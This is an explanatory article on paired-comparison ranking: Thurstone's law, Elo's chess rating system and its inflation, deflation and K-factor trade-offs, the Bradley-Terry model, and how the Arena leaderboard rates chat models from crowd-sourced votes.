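# Elo ratings from chess to crowd-sourced chatbot leaderboards

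## Ranking by comparing two things at a time

Paired comparison is a way to measure qualities that have no ready-made scale. Judges look at pairs of items and pick the better one in each, and a statistical procedure turns their choices into one number per item. Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s to scale qualities such as the heaviness of weights and the excellence of handwriting. Chess federations use a related method, developed by the physicist Arpad Elo, to rate players from their games. Since 2023, the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) has applied the idea to AI chat models. Visitors compare answers from two models, and their votes produce a ranking that AI companies cite widely.

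### Why two at a time

A teacher marking thirty essays out of ten must decide what a seven means and hold to that standard through the whole pile. A second teacher's marks are comparable only if both teachers mean the same thing by a seven. People are bad at applying a standard this consistently. In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci described how a mark shifts with the range and mix of the other items a judge has seen, so the same essay tends to get a higher mark in a weak pile than in a strong one.

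A judge comparing two essays does not need a personal scoring scale. A harsh judge is harsh towards both, so the harshness largely cancels out. This is why Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons for Arena. They explain in their paper, *Chatbot Arena*, that they could hardly set one grading standard for a large and changing crowd, so they asked only which of two answers was better.

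Comparing two things at a time has drawbacks. One of two dreadful essays still wins, so comparisons don't show how good either one is in absolute terms, and a verdict alone doesn't show whether the winner was slightly or vastly better. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Five items make 10 pairs, while 50 make 1,225, and no panel of judges will cover them all evenly. Ranking the items therefore requires a theory for inferring how uncompared pairs would turn out from the pairs people have compared.

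### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927, Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which explains why a person who compares the same two weights repeatedly does not always give the same answer. Thurstone proposed that each item has a typical value on a mental scale, but the impression it makes on any one occasion is somewhat above or below that value. The judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. The item with the lower typical value often wins when the two values are close and rarely wins when they are far apart, so the share of comparisons that an item wins indicates the size of the gap.

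Noise in the judgments makes it possible to measure how far apart two things are. A judge who never wavered would pick the heavier weight every time, whether the difference was a gram or a kilogram, so the results would give only the order of the weights.

In symbols, let S₁ and S₂ be the hidden values of two items, σ₁ and σ₂ the spread of the impressions that each one makes, and r the correlation between the two impressions within a single judgment. Thurstone's law is then

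S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where x₁₂ is the share of wins, converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. A share of 50% converts to 0, a share of 84% to about 1. The correlation r covers, among other things, the judge's mood. Someone who feels generous may see more merit than usual in both handwriting samples at once, which makes r positive and leaves less noise in the difference between them.

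Thurstone worked through five cases of increasing simplicity. In the simplest, all items have the same spread and the impressions are uncorrelated, so the square root simplifies to 1.4142 times the common spread. For example, if judges comparing handwriting samples prefer sample A to sample B in 76 comparisons out of 100, the conversion gives 0.71. Multiplying this by 1.4142 puts A about one unit above B, where the unit is the common spread. If the judges also prefer B to a third sample, C, in 76 comparisons out of 100, A stands two units above C, and the law predicts that A will win about 92 comparisons out of 100 against C. If A won only 60, that would count against the assumption that all three samples lie on one line.

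Thurstone set one item as the zero of his scale, but he could have chosen any other, because only the differences between items have meaning. The same is true of the ratings of chess players and chat models.

The rating systems for chess and for chatbots both rely on the convenient assumption of equal spread, but Thurstone warned that it "should not be made without experimental test". The companion paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of the error it can cause. Judges prefer B to A in 71% of comparisons and C to B in 71%, so the two gaps look identical. But the three items have different spreads, and once Thurstone accounts for this, one gap is only two-thirds the size of the other. If people's impressions of an item vary widely from one occasion to the next, the item will look closer to the others than it is.

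Thurstone wrote the law for one observer who judges each pair many times. Extending it to a crowd, in which each person judges each pair once, requires assuming that impressions also form a bell curve across people. Thurstone thought this was probably safe for lifted weights. He was less certain about handwriting, but accepted the assumption for practical purposes so long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". If half the judges love slanted handwriting and the other half hate it, a slanted sample and an upright one will each win half the time. The formula will then put them at the same point on the scale, even though no judge considers them equal.

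### Chat models, prompts and preferences

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer requests. The prompt is whatever the user gives it, such as a question, an instruction, or computer code with a description of a problem. Because chat models usually choose partly at random among likely continuations, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

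Developers have long tested such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Chiang and colleagues point out that the questions are rarely open-ended, that they can leak into the text later models learn from, and that no answer key could exist for many of the things people ask of a chat model. There is no single correct condolence letter, for example, but developers can ask people which of two letters they prefer.

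Records of such choices, each with the prompt, the two answers and the verdict, are called preference data. Researchers collected such data before Arena, though often from small groups. Chiang and colleagues compare Arena's dataset with one from the AI company Anthropic that contained 338,704 conversations from 143 people. In January 2024, Arena's contained 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people.

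Preference data can train models as well as rank them. Developers usually begin by building a reward model, which learns from preference data to predict which answer people will prefer and gives each new answer a score. This score plays much the same role as Thurstone's hidden value. The developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. A person who votes on a website may therefore influence the next generation of models as well as the ranking of the present one. Arena tells new users on its *How It Works* page that it shares some of their feedback with model developers.

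### One battle, from the user's side

Arena calls each comparison a battle. Arena sets no questions of its own, so the visitor types a prompt, perhaps a request to explain inflation to a ten-year-old. The visitor then sees answers from two models side by side, with the models' names hidden.

A visitor votes by clicking one of four buttons. Two are for decisive votes, one for each answer. The third is for a tie, and the fourth is for "both are bad", which records a little of the absolute judgment that paired comparison otherwise leaves out. (Thurstone did not allow his observers to judge two things equal.) A visitor who cannot yet decide may send another message to the same two models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). After the vote, Arena shows the names of both models. If the visitor continues the chat, Arena draws a new anonymous pair. Sometimes the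 name shown is a code name for a model that its company has not yet released.

Hiding the models' names before the vote matters because a famous name could easily sway the choice. From the start, the researchers counted only votes that people cast while the names were hidden. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, so a visitor's vote would not count if they had coaxed a model into naming its maker.

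Voters are unpaid, and nobody tells them what to look for. Arena told new members in a greeting, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" A vote doesn't record the voter's reasons or the strength of the preference, so choosing an answer for its accuracy looks the same as choosing one for its charm, and a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

LMSYS, a research collective based at the University of California, Berkeley, built the site. Its members had just released a chat model, Vicuna, and lacked a good way to compare it with the many other new models. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first results in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena*, on 3 May 2023. They ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes collected in roughly a week. Vicuna came first with a rating of 1169, and a model from Stability AI came last with 858. The researchers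 wanted a system that could handle many models without testing every pair, place a new model after few trials, and give one clear order. They took the Elo system from chess and later replaced it with the closely related Bradley-Terry model.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. In September 2024 it moved to its own address, lmarena.ai. The collective had always run several projects, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence as the reason for the move. In April 2025 the team turned the project into a company called LMArena. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* quotes its promise that the leaderboard "will never be biased towards (or against) any provider", meaning any company or laboratory that submits models. It took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026. By then people were also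 using the site to compare images, video and software, and Arena explained that it had outgrown the "LM", short for language model.

The most recent vote count is in *$100M in eight months*, a post of 29 June 2026 by Arena's chief executive and co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos. It reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Fourteen months earlier, Arena had announced 3 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), a press report published the same day as the post, gives only "more than 10 million" evaluations, which seems to be the number of visitors instead. In October the company raised its claim to tens of millions of visitors a month, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). However, *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) reports the figure as visits, which would count a regular user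 many times.

These totals cover the whole platform, and the ranking of chat models uses only part of them. There is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of the conversations without a vote took place in modes where the user talks to a single chosen model, and in others the visitor presumably read the answers and left without voting.

### A win and a preference

In chess, the rules determine who wins, and spectators' opinions of the play don't affect the result. Both players are trying to win, so the noise in the record comes mostly from how well they play on a given day. A chess rating summarizes a player's past results and predicts future ones.

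On Arena, two models answer a prompt and a person chooses the winner. Another person shown the same answers might choose differently without being wrong. Some of the noise still comes from the competitors, since a model's answers vary, but much of it comes from who votes and what they ask.

Thurstone was willing to measure preferences. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he deliberately put the law to a severe test by applying it to people's liking for different nationalities, and in *The Measurement of Value* he later called its unit of measurement "frankly subjective". But he insisted that an experimenter first specify what the judges are to compare, whether weight, greyness or excellence of handwriting. Arena asks its visitors which answer best fits their needs, and a programmer with a broken script needs something very different from someone who wants a limerick. Whether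 all those choices fit on a single scale has to be determined from the votes themselves.

When it took its present name, the company described a scientific mission to measure the frontier of AI. Five months later, Angelopoulos compared taking part to democracy and called voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". A measurement should be the same whoever takes it, but an election result should depend on who votes. The formula calculates ratings the same way from checkmates or matters of taste. In chess, a player rated above another can be expected to win more of their games. What does a higher rating mean when each "game" is one person's preference?

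## How Elo's chess system works

The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings corresponds to the share of points the higher-rated player is expected to score over many games. Earlier chess ratings had no such exact meaning, and Arpad Elo built his system to supply one.

### From Harkness to Elo

The US Chess Federation published its first rating list in 1950, using a system that the tournament organizer Kenneth Harkness had devised. After each event, the federation averaged the ratings of a player's opponents. It then added ten points for each percentage point by which the player's score exceeded 50%, or subtracted ten for each percentage point below. A player who scored 2½ out of 11 (22.7%) against opponents averaging 1850 was 27.3 percentage points below 50%, and so received a rating of 1577.

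Players could easily check this sum, and the lists mostly agreed with the opinions of knowledgeable players. But ten points per percentage point is an arbitrary rate, and even a perfect score adds only 500 points to the opponents' average. Taken literally, the rule would give a 2400 player who won every game against a field of 1500s a new rating of 2000. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) objected that a formula nobody has developed from first principles is likely to hide assumptions that don't match reality.

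Elo was a chess master who taught physics at Marquette University in Wisconsin. In 1959, the president of the US Chess Federation (USCF) made him chairman of a committee to revise its ratings. Elo saw rating players as a measurement problem and thought nobody had yet treated it as one. The USCF adopted his system in 1960. The world federation, FIDE, followed in 1970 and used the ratings to help award titles such as grandmaster. György Karoly and Roger Cook developed a system on the same principles in New South Wales at almost the same time. Elo called his the USCF Rating System and the International Rating System, and accepted the name "Elo system" only in his 1978 book.

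### From a rating gap to an expected score

Elo assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around an average. The rating is an estimate of that average. He set the standard deviation at 200 points because chess players were already used to classes 200 points wide. About two-thirds of an 1800 player's performances should then fall between 1600 and 2000.

Nobody can observe a performance directly, only the result of the game, so Elo worked with the difference between two performances. As in the simplest case of Thurstone's law, the spread of that difference is √2 times the spread that both players' performances share, or about 283 points here. When the ratings differ by 200 points, the stronger player has a 76% chance of outperforming the weaker.

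Elo tested the assumption on 1,514 players at the US Open tournaments of 1973 to 1975. He subtracted each player's expected score over twelve rounds from the actual score. If the differences followed a bell curve, 68.2% would lie within one standard deviation of zero, and 68.7% did.

He also considered the logistic curve, which looks almost the same in the middle but allows more upsets at large gaps. The US federation later switched to it, having found that it fitted actual results better, particularly those of weaker players. It also has a much simpler formula. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

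E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The 400 in the logistic formula sets the scale: if A is rated 400 points above B, A is expected to score ten points for every one that B scores, or 91% of the total. With an 800-point lead, the ratio is a hundred to one. FIDE still uses a table based on Elo's bell curve, but its *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the logistic formula as a close approximation. Both give 76% at a gap of 200 points, while at 400 points the table gives 92%, compared with the formula's 91%.

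### Updating a rating after a game

A player's new rating, R′, depends on the old rating R, the expected score E and the actual score S:

R′ = R + K(S − E)

S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant K, called the K-factor, determines how much one game changes the rating.

Suppose a 1600 player meets an 1800 player. The exponent is 200/400 = 0.5, and 10 to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16, so E = 1/4.16 = 0.24. If K is 20, the 1600 player's rating changes as follows:

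- A win adds 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points.
- A draw adds 20 × (0.5 − 0.24) = 5.2 points.
- A loss costs 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points.

If the 1800 player also has a K of 20, that player's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

For a whole tournament, one can add up the expected scores and correct the rating once. Elo's example is the Hungarian grandmaster Lajos Portisch, who entered a 1975 tournament at Wijk aan Zee with a rating of 2635. His expected scores against his 15 opponents added up to 9.66. He scored 10.5, so with K at 10 his rating rose by 8.4 points.

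Elo kept chess's long tradition of counting a draw as half a win. As a result, an expected score doesn't show how many draws to expect. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5 whether they draw every game or each win half of them. When Anatoly Karpov played Viktor Korchnoi in 1974, his 70-point lead gave him an expected 14.4 points from 24 games. He won by 12½ to 11½, and 19 of the games were draws, a number the formula doesn't predict.

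### Why the update corrects itself, and what K trades off

If a player's rating is right, the gains and losses cancel out over many games. If it is too low, the player scores above expectation and the rating climbs. For example, if the 1600 player is really as strong as a 1700, they will average 0.36 per game against 1800 players instead of the expected 0.24, and gain about 2.4 points a game. The average gain falls to about 1.3 points when the rating reaches 1650, and to zero at 1700. This assumes that the opponents' ratings are right.

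A large K lets the rating of an improving player rise faster, but it also lets luck move the rating further. With K at 20, five straight wins against equal opponents add nearly 50 points, whether the player has improved or was just lucky. A small K reduces the effect of such runs but leaves an improving player underrated for longer. According to FIDE's comments, a rating "turns over" in about 75 games when K is 10 and in about 30 when K is 25.

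FIDE (2023) therefore varies K in its current regulations. K is 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games, and for juniors rated under 2300. Most other players have a K of 20, which drops permanently to 10 once they reach 2400. When opponents have different K-factors, the winner's gain differs from the loser's loss. If a junior with a K of 40 beats an equally rated adult with a K of 20, the junior gains 20 points and the adult loses 10, so the total number of points in the system rises by 10.

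No choice of K makes ratings exact. Elo calculated that an estimate from five games has a standard deviation of about 126 points, and that 100 games still leave it at 28. Because the player's form and the opponents' form both change, he compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork on choppy water with a metre stick waving in the wind.

### Deflation, inflation and separate pools

People usually enter competitive chess as weak players and leave as stronger ones, taking points from their opponents as they improve. Elo saw that if a federation doesn't add new points to the pool of rated players, ratings will fall over the years, even for players who are as good as ever. He compared this effect, called deflation, to falling prices under the gold standard, when economies grew but the supply of money did not.

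At the US Opens, juniors rated under 1700 gained an average of 30.8 points, while adults rated above 1700 lost an average of 10.7. Elo's remedies for these losses included bonus points for exceptional results and a higher K for developing players. He also suggested rating newcomers first, then using their new ratings to calculate their opponents' rating changes.

Ratings can also inflate. For a long time, FIDE removed players from its list when they fell below 2200. A player whose true strength was just under 2200 could therefore be listed only while overrated, and lost the surplus points to other players before dropping off. In 1979, only one active player had a rating above 2700. By September 2012, there were 44. The increase could reflect inflation or better chess, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Computer analysis of the moves in tournament games from 1976 to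 2009 suggests little or no inflation.

Ratings are also hard to compare between groups that rarely play each other. Adding 300 points to every rating in a group does not change the expected scores within it, so two isolated groups can have the same ratings but very different strengths. Only games between the groups can put their ratings on the same scale. At the 1972 Brazilian championship, six of the 19 players had FIDE ratings, and Elo showed how to use their results to rate the other 13. US ratings still tend to be 50 to 100 points higher than FIDE ratings. Chess programs have ratings above 3500, but these usually come from games between programs, so they are not directly comparable with a grandmaster's 2700.

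### Favourites who fall short

If ratings are accurate, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76%. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, compared this with five years of real games. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that these favourites scored only 68%, and that players with a 500-point lead scored about 85%. According to an earlier account of the work, *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, players with a 400-point lead scored 87% in 2008–2012 but 79% in 2021–2023.

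| Favourite's lead | FIDE's table | Logistic formula | Actual score in recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 76% | 76% | 68% |
| 400 points | 92% | 91% | 79% |
| 500 points | 96% | 95% | about 85% |

Switching curves would hardly help, since the two differ by at most one percentage point and both miss the results by at least eight. Sonas concluded that the ratings themselves were too spread out, after suspecting the table for a while. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated near 1000 performed as if rated 1144, and players rated near 2200 performed as if rated 1865. Between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the ratings implied.

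Players in the middle of the list did better than predicted against stronger opponents and worse against weaker ones. Such errors can cancel out in a player's tournament total, so Elo's test at the US Opens could easily have missed them.

Sonas traced the problem mainly to newcomers' initial ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new ratings fell between 1600 and 1899. Some newcomers started too low and others too high, and the effects roughly balanced. In later years, the most common new ratings were between 1000 and 1199. Many of these players were much stronger than their ratings, and they took points from established opponents, who became underrated and took points from others in turn. Sonas rejected the argument that the system would correct itself if FIDE waited, because underrated newcomers keep arriving every month.

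In response, FIDE gave everyone rated below 2000 a one-time increase in March 2024. The increase was 40% of the distance to 2000, so a 1000 player rose to 1400 and a 1500 player to 1700. FIDE now calculates a newcomer's first rating as if the player had also drawn two games against 1800 opponents, which pulls extreme first results towards the middle. The lowest possible rating is now 1400. In simulations on games from 2022 and 2023, Sonas found that the full increase would have removed about two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores.

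It may not have been enough, because in June 2025 *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reported that the average rating was still falling and that ratings above 2000 were still deflating. The deflation above 2000 is stronger evidence than the falling average. About 3,500 players join the list each month, and if most of them are weak, the average will fall even when every rating is correct.

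### Choosing opponents

When calculating ratings, FIDE has long treated any gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400. The favourite's expected score therefore never exceeds 92%, and a grandmaster with a K of 10 gains at least 0.8 points for a win, however weak the opponent. This cap does no harm for most players, as Sonas found that favourites rated below 2400 averaged 92% or less in games with gaps this large in every period he examined. The strongest players can score above 92%, so they can gain points by playing people they almost always beat.

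In September 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's highest-rated players, won all 11 of his games in the Louisiana and Iowa state championships against opponents rated no higher than 2250. He gained nine points, but *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) explains that he played mainly to reach the 40 games he needed to qualify for the tournament that selects the world champion's challenger. FIDE removed the 400-point cap for players rated 2650 or above from 1 October. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, as writing, "No more farming." Under the new rule, Nakamura scored 5½ out of 6 at his next open tournament, in Canada, and lost 3.4 points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025).

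Without the cap, the table gives an elite player an expected score of 100% against someone more than 735 points lower, so the player gains nothing for a win and loses five points for a draw. Sonas told Friedel that players rated 2600 to 2799 had scored 96.5% in 199 games against opponents below 2000, which is higher than the expected score with the cap but lower than the table's 100%. A 2650 player who made a typical score of 12½ out of 13 in such games would have gained about five points with the cap and would lose about five without it. Sonas suggested that a cap at 500 or 600 points would have been more accurate.

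Players can also protect an Elo rating by not playing, since it changes only when they play. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of the card game Magic: The Gathering, stopped using Elo ratings for its tournaments partly because players were staying away to protect theirs.

### What Glicko adds

A player who has competed every week for a year and one who has just returned after five years away may both be rated 1700, but the first rating is much more trustworthy. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), the statistician Mark Glickman writes that Elo's system treats all ratings as equally precise, which he calls its basic weakness.

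In the 1990s, Glickman created the Glicko system, which gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation, to measure the uncertainty in their rating. The deviation shrinks as a player plays more games and grows during a long absence. A player with a large deviation gains or loses more from each result, while their opponent's rating moves less, because beating someone of unknown strength is weak evidence of skill. FIDE's higher K for newcomers roughly matches Glicko's larger changes for uncertain players, but it doesn't reduce the changes to their opponents' ratings.

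Uncertainty about an opponent's rating also lowers the favourite's expected score. A 1900 player should score 76% against a player who is certainly a 1700. If the opponent is equally likely to be a 1600 or an 1800, the expected score averages 74.5%, because it rises less against a 1600 than it falls against an 1800. Uncertainty of this size would explain only a small part of the shortfall that Sonas found.

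The websites Chess.com and Lichess use versions of Glicko. FIDE has stayed with Elo, even though newer systems seem superior, as Berg notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. One reason is that players can check their own ratings with a table and a pocket calculator. Sonas thought this important enough to rule out more complicated fixes.

### Why the system suits chess

Elo's method requires a result that everyone accepts, which the rules of chess provide. The game must also have been played. When Bobby Fischer failed to appear for the second game of his 1972 match against Boris Spassky, Spassky received the point, but Elo left the game out of his calculations.

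For Elo ratings to be accurate, both players must be trying to win. Most are, but some lose on purpose to lower their rating and get into a lower section of a tournament, where the prizes are easier to win. The US federation limits this with rating floors, which a player's rating can't fall below. For many players, the floor is about 200 points below their highest rating.

A player's strength must also change slowly relative to how often they play, or their rating will always be out of date. This is true of most adults but often not of children, who can improve greatly between two tournaments. Elo considered children the main cause of rating deflation.

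A chess rating measures results, not the quality of play. Elo mentioned that a panel of experts could mark every move, as judges do in gymnastics, but his system doesn't need one. A player who wins because the opponent gives away a queen gains as many points as they would have with a brilliant sacrifice. This is reasonable because the rating is meant to predict the score of the next game.

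## The Bradley-Terry model and why it replaced Elo

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players in 1929, thirty years before Elo took charge of the US federation's committee. It uses the same curve as the logistic Elo formula but calculates all the ratings at once from the whole record of games. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed the same model in 1952, and it is now named after them. In December 2023, Arena replaced Elo's game-by-game updates with the Bradley-Terry model.

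### The model and its fit

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

In the Bradley-Terry model, a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 2 in 60% of games, or at odds of 3 to 2. If a competitor's rating is the logarithm of its strength, the log-odds of A beating B equal A's rating minus B's. With base-10 logarithms multiplied by 400, this is the logistic formula for the expected score in chess. A rating gap therefore means the same thing in Elo and Bradley-Terry, which differ only in how they calculate the ratings.

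The model is also closely related to Thurstone's law. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen arguments that lead to Bradley-Terry. One starts from Thurstone's noisy impressions but replaces the bell curve with a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry exactly. In practice, Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry usually give very similar results.

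To find the scores, statisticians ask which ones would have made the observed results most probable. Suppose A has won six games out of ten against B. If the two were equal, this particular sequence of wins and losses would have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If A were 70 points stronger and won 60% of the time, the probability would be 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.00119. At a gap of 200 points it falls to 0.00064. The best estimate is the 70-point gap. With many competitors, the quantity to maximize is

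L = the product, over all games, of P(the winner beats the loser)

which statisticians call the likelihood. Zermelo showed that it has a single peak and that repeated small corrections will reach it.

Today the same calculation is a routine case of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how inputs change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, each comparison becomes a row of numbers with 1 for one competitor, −1 for the other and 0 for everyone else. The regression returns one coefficient per competitor, which is that competitor's score.

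The best-fitting scores make every competitor's expected number of wins, added up over the games it played, equal its actual number of wins. If a chat model had won 600 votes and the scores implied only 580, raising its score would improve the fit. Once the schedule is fixed, the scores depend only on how many games each competitor won, not on which opponents it beat. An upset against the top model adds no more than a routine win over the weakest one, because the fit already accounts for the strength of everyone the competitor faced. Hamilton and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry is the only model in which scores depend on win totals alone.

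### Elo as one small step

Each Elo update uses one game to move the ratings slightly towards the values that maximize the likelihood of the results. Let E be player A's expected score. If A wins, the result had probability E, and raising A's rating increases the logarithm of that probability at a rate of 1 − E. If A loses, the result had probability 1 − E, and lowering A's rating increases the logarithm at a rate of E. In both cases the best correction is proportional to S − E, the actual score minus the expected one. Multiplying this difference by a constant K gives Elo's rule.

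Computer scientists call this procedure stochastic gradient descent and use it to train most modern AI systems. The K-factor is the step size (*Modelling Competitive Sports*, 2017). Elo's update is a gradient step only with the logistic curve. With the bell curve that Elo first used, a gradient step would need an extra factor that varies with the rating gap, according to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021).

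Because the step never shrinks, the ratings keep moving around the peak instead of settling there. Even so, *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proved that each player's average predicted win rate approaches the actual one over a long sequence of games, whatever the order of results, and illustrated this on Arena votes. So Elo matches expected wins to actual wins on average over time, while the batch fit (the fit to all games together) matches them exactly.

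An Elo rating can still be far off on any particular day. Suppose A and B start level and win ten games each, with K at 32. A finishes about 130 points behind if A wins the first ten games and B the last ten, and about 130 points ahead if the order is reversed. The batch fit rates them equal in both cases because the order of the games doesn't change the product of probabilities it maximizes.

Chess players' skill changes over time, so it is sensible for Elo to give last month's games more weight than last year's. Ten losses in a row, for example, are some evidence that a player has got worse.

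### Why Arena switched

A chat model doesn't improve with practice or lose form, so unless its developers change it, a vote from last spring is as informative as one from yesterday. Elo loses most of the information in older votes. With K at 32 and evenly matched opponents whose ratings stay fixed, the effect of any one vote on a rating shrinks by about 4.6% with each later battle, and less than a tenth of it remains after 50 battles. A smaller K preserves old votes for longer, but a new model then takes longer to reach an accurate rating.

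Arena faced this trade-off from the start. Chiang and colleagues announced the switch to Bradley-Terry on the LMSYS blog in December 2023, when they had about 130,000 votes. They explained that the Elo ratings had varied considerably and that they had tried to tune K. They had eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, run Elo on each and combined the results. This steadied the ratings, but the margins of error were too wide.

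According to the blog post, a chatbot leaderboard doesn't need Elo's updates because Arena holds every vote in one place and most of the models do not change. Chess organizers around the world, by contrast, must be able to update ratings separately. The Bradley-Terry ratings were very close to the shuffled Elo averages and ranked the models in almost the same order, so the main benefits of the switch were steadier ratings and better margins of error.

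However, companies can change a model that runs on their own computers without telling anyone, so Arena began to list dated versions separately instead of pooling them. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. The gap surprised Chiang and colleagues, who could not say whether users really preferred the older version. The voters might have changed in the meantime, or the older version might have benefited because it was withdrawn in June, before it could be compared with newer models. The researchers put it back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

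The first of these explanations weakens the case for the batch fit, which also assumes that voters don't change. Elo would at least follow a change in their taste. Arena acknowledges this in a later post on its scoring methods, which describes an online score's failure to converge as both its benefit and its drawback.

### Tests on simulated and real votes

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of games affects Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 games between two models of fixed strength, then shuffled the games and recalculated the ratings. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, it stayed ahead in any order. When it won 51%, ratings from a single order often put the weaker model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 orders stabilized the ratings.

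Elo causes only part of this problem. A share of 51% in 1,000 games has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the results are barely enough to tell the two models apart, and a batch fit would sometimes rank them wrongly too. But a batch fit would always give the same ratings for the same games, whatever their order, whereas Elo can rank a model with fewer wins higher just because its wins came late.

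A very small K caused a different mistake. In one simulation, three models started at 1400. A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K at 1, the ratings averaged over 100 orderings of the games put C at 1361 and B at 1343, although B was stronger. Boubdir and colleagues concluded that the rating changes were too small to reach the right order in the games available. On real Arena votes, Claude 1 won 59% of its decisive votes against Claude 2.1 and stayed ahead in every setting. The two GPT-4 versions split their decisive votes 51% to 49%, and their order in single runs changed depending on K.

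*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating. The Markov chain method ranks models by how often an imaginary walker visits them as it moves between models, usually towards the winner of a random match. The paper used 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models and a smaller dataset, SLAM, in which 11 models had met about equally often.

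In their first test, they took trios of models in which voters mostly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. In the second, they held back a quarter of the votes and scored how well predicted wins matched actual wins, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Method | Trios kept in order, Arena | Trios kept in order, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
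|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo's better predictions on Arena are puzzling because it uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry and fits the earlier votes less closely. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Elo's advantage to the uneven number of battles per model, which ranged from fewer than 1,000 to more than 30,000. They found that Bradley-Terry overrated models with very lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Their scoring may add to the difference, because it averages over pairs of models and so gives a pair with a handful of votes as much weight as one with thousands.

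They still advise against Elo, because its results depended heavily on K and remained unstable after more than 1,000 shuffles. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or evenly matched datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones such as Arena's. Glicko's advantage is that it keeps a new model from rising too high on a few lucky votes. But it kept far fewer trios in order than Bradley-Terry did, and Arena can warn readers when a score rests on little evidence by publishing a margin of error with it.

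A rating model can predict well even if its assumptions are false. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that real games do not follow a Bradley-Terry model with fixed player strengths. Even so, Elo and similar simple systems predicted results in chess, tennis, Scrabble, Go and several other games better than more complex systems that could capture how the games differ from that model.

### The product rule

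Fifty chat models form 1,225 pairs, but Bradley-Terry can calculate the odds for every pair from only 49 independent score differences. It can do this because it assumes that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, which correspond to rating gaps of 70.4 and 147.2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C are the product of those odds, 3.5, so A should win 77.8% of decisive votes against C, even if no voter has compared the two. The rating gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, 217.6 points.

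If people do compare A and C, their votes may not match the prediction. A might beat B because it writes tidier code, and B might beat C because it writes livelier stories, but C might also write tidy code. If voters prefer A to C only 65% of the time, no three scores can reproduce 60% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 65% for A over C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted scores give 55.2%, 65.2% and 69.8% instead, each wrong by 4.8 percentage points. A's rating lead over B shrinks from 70 points to 36, although voters' opinions of those two models have not changed.

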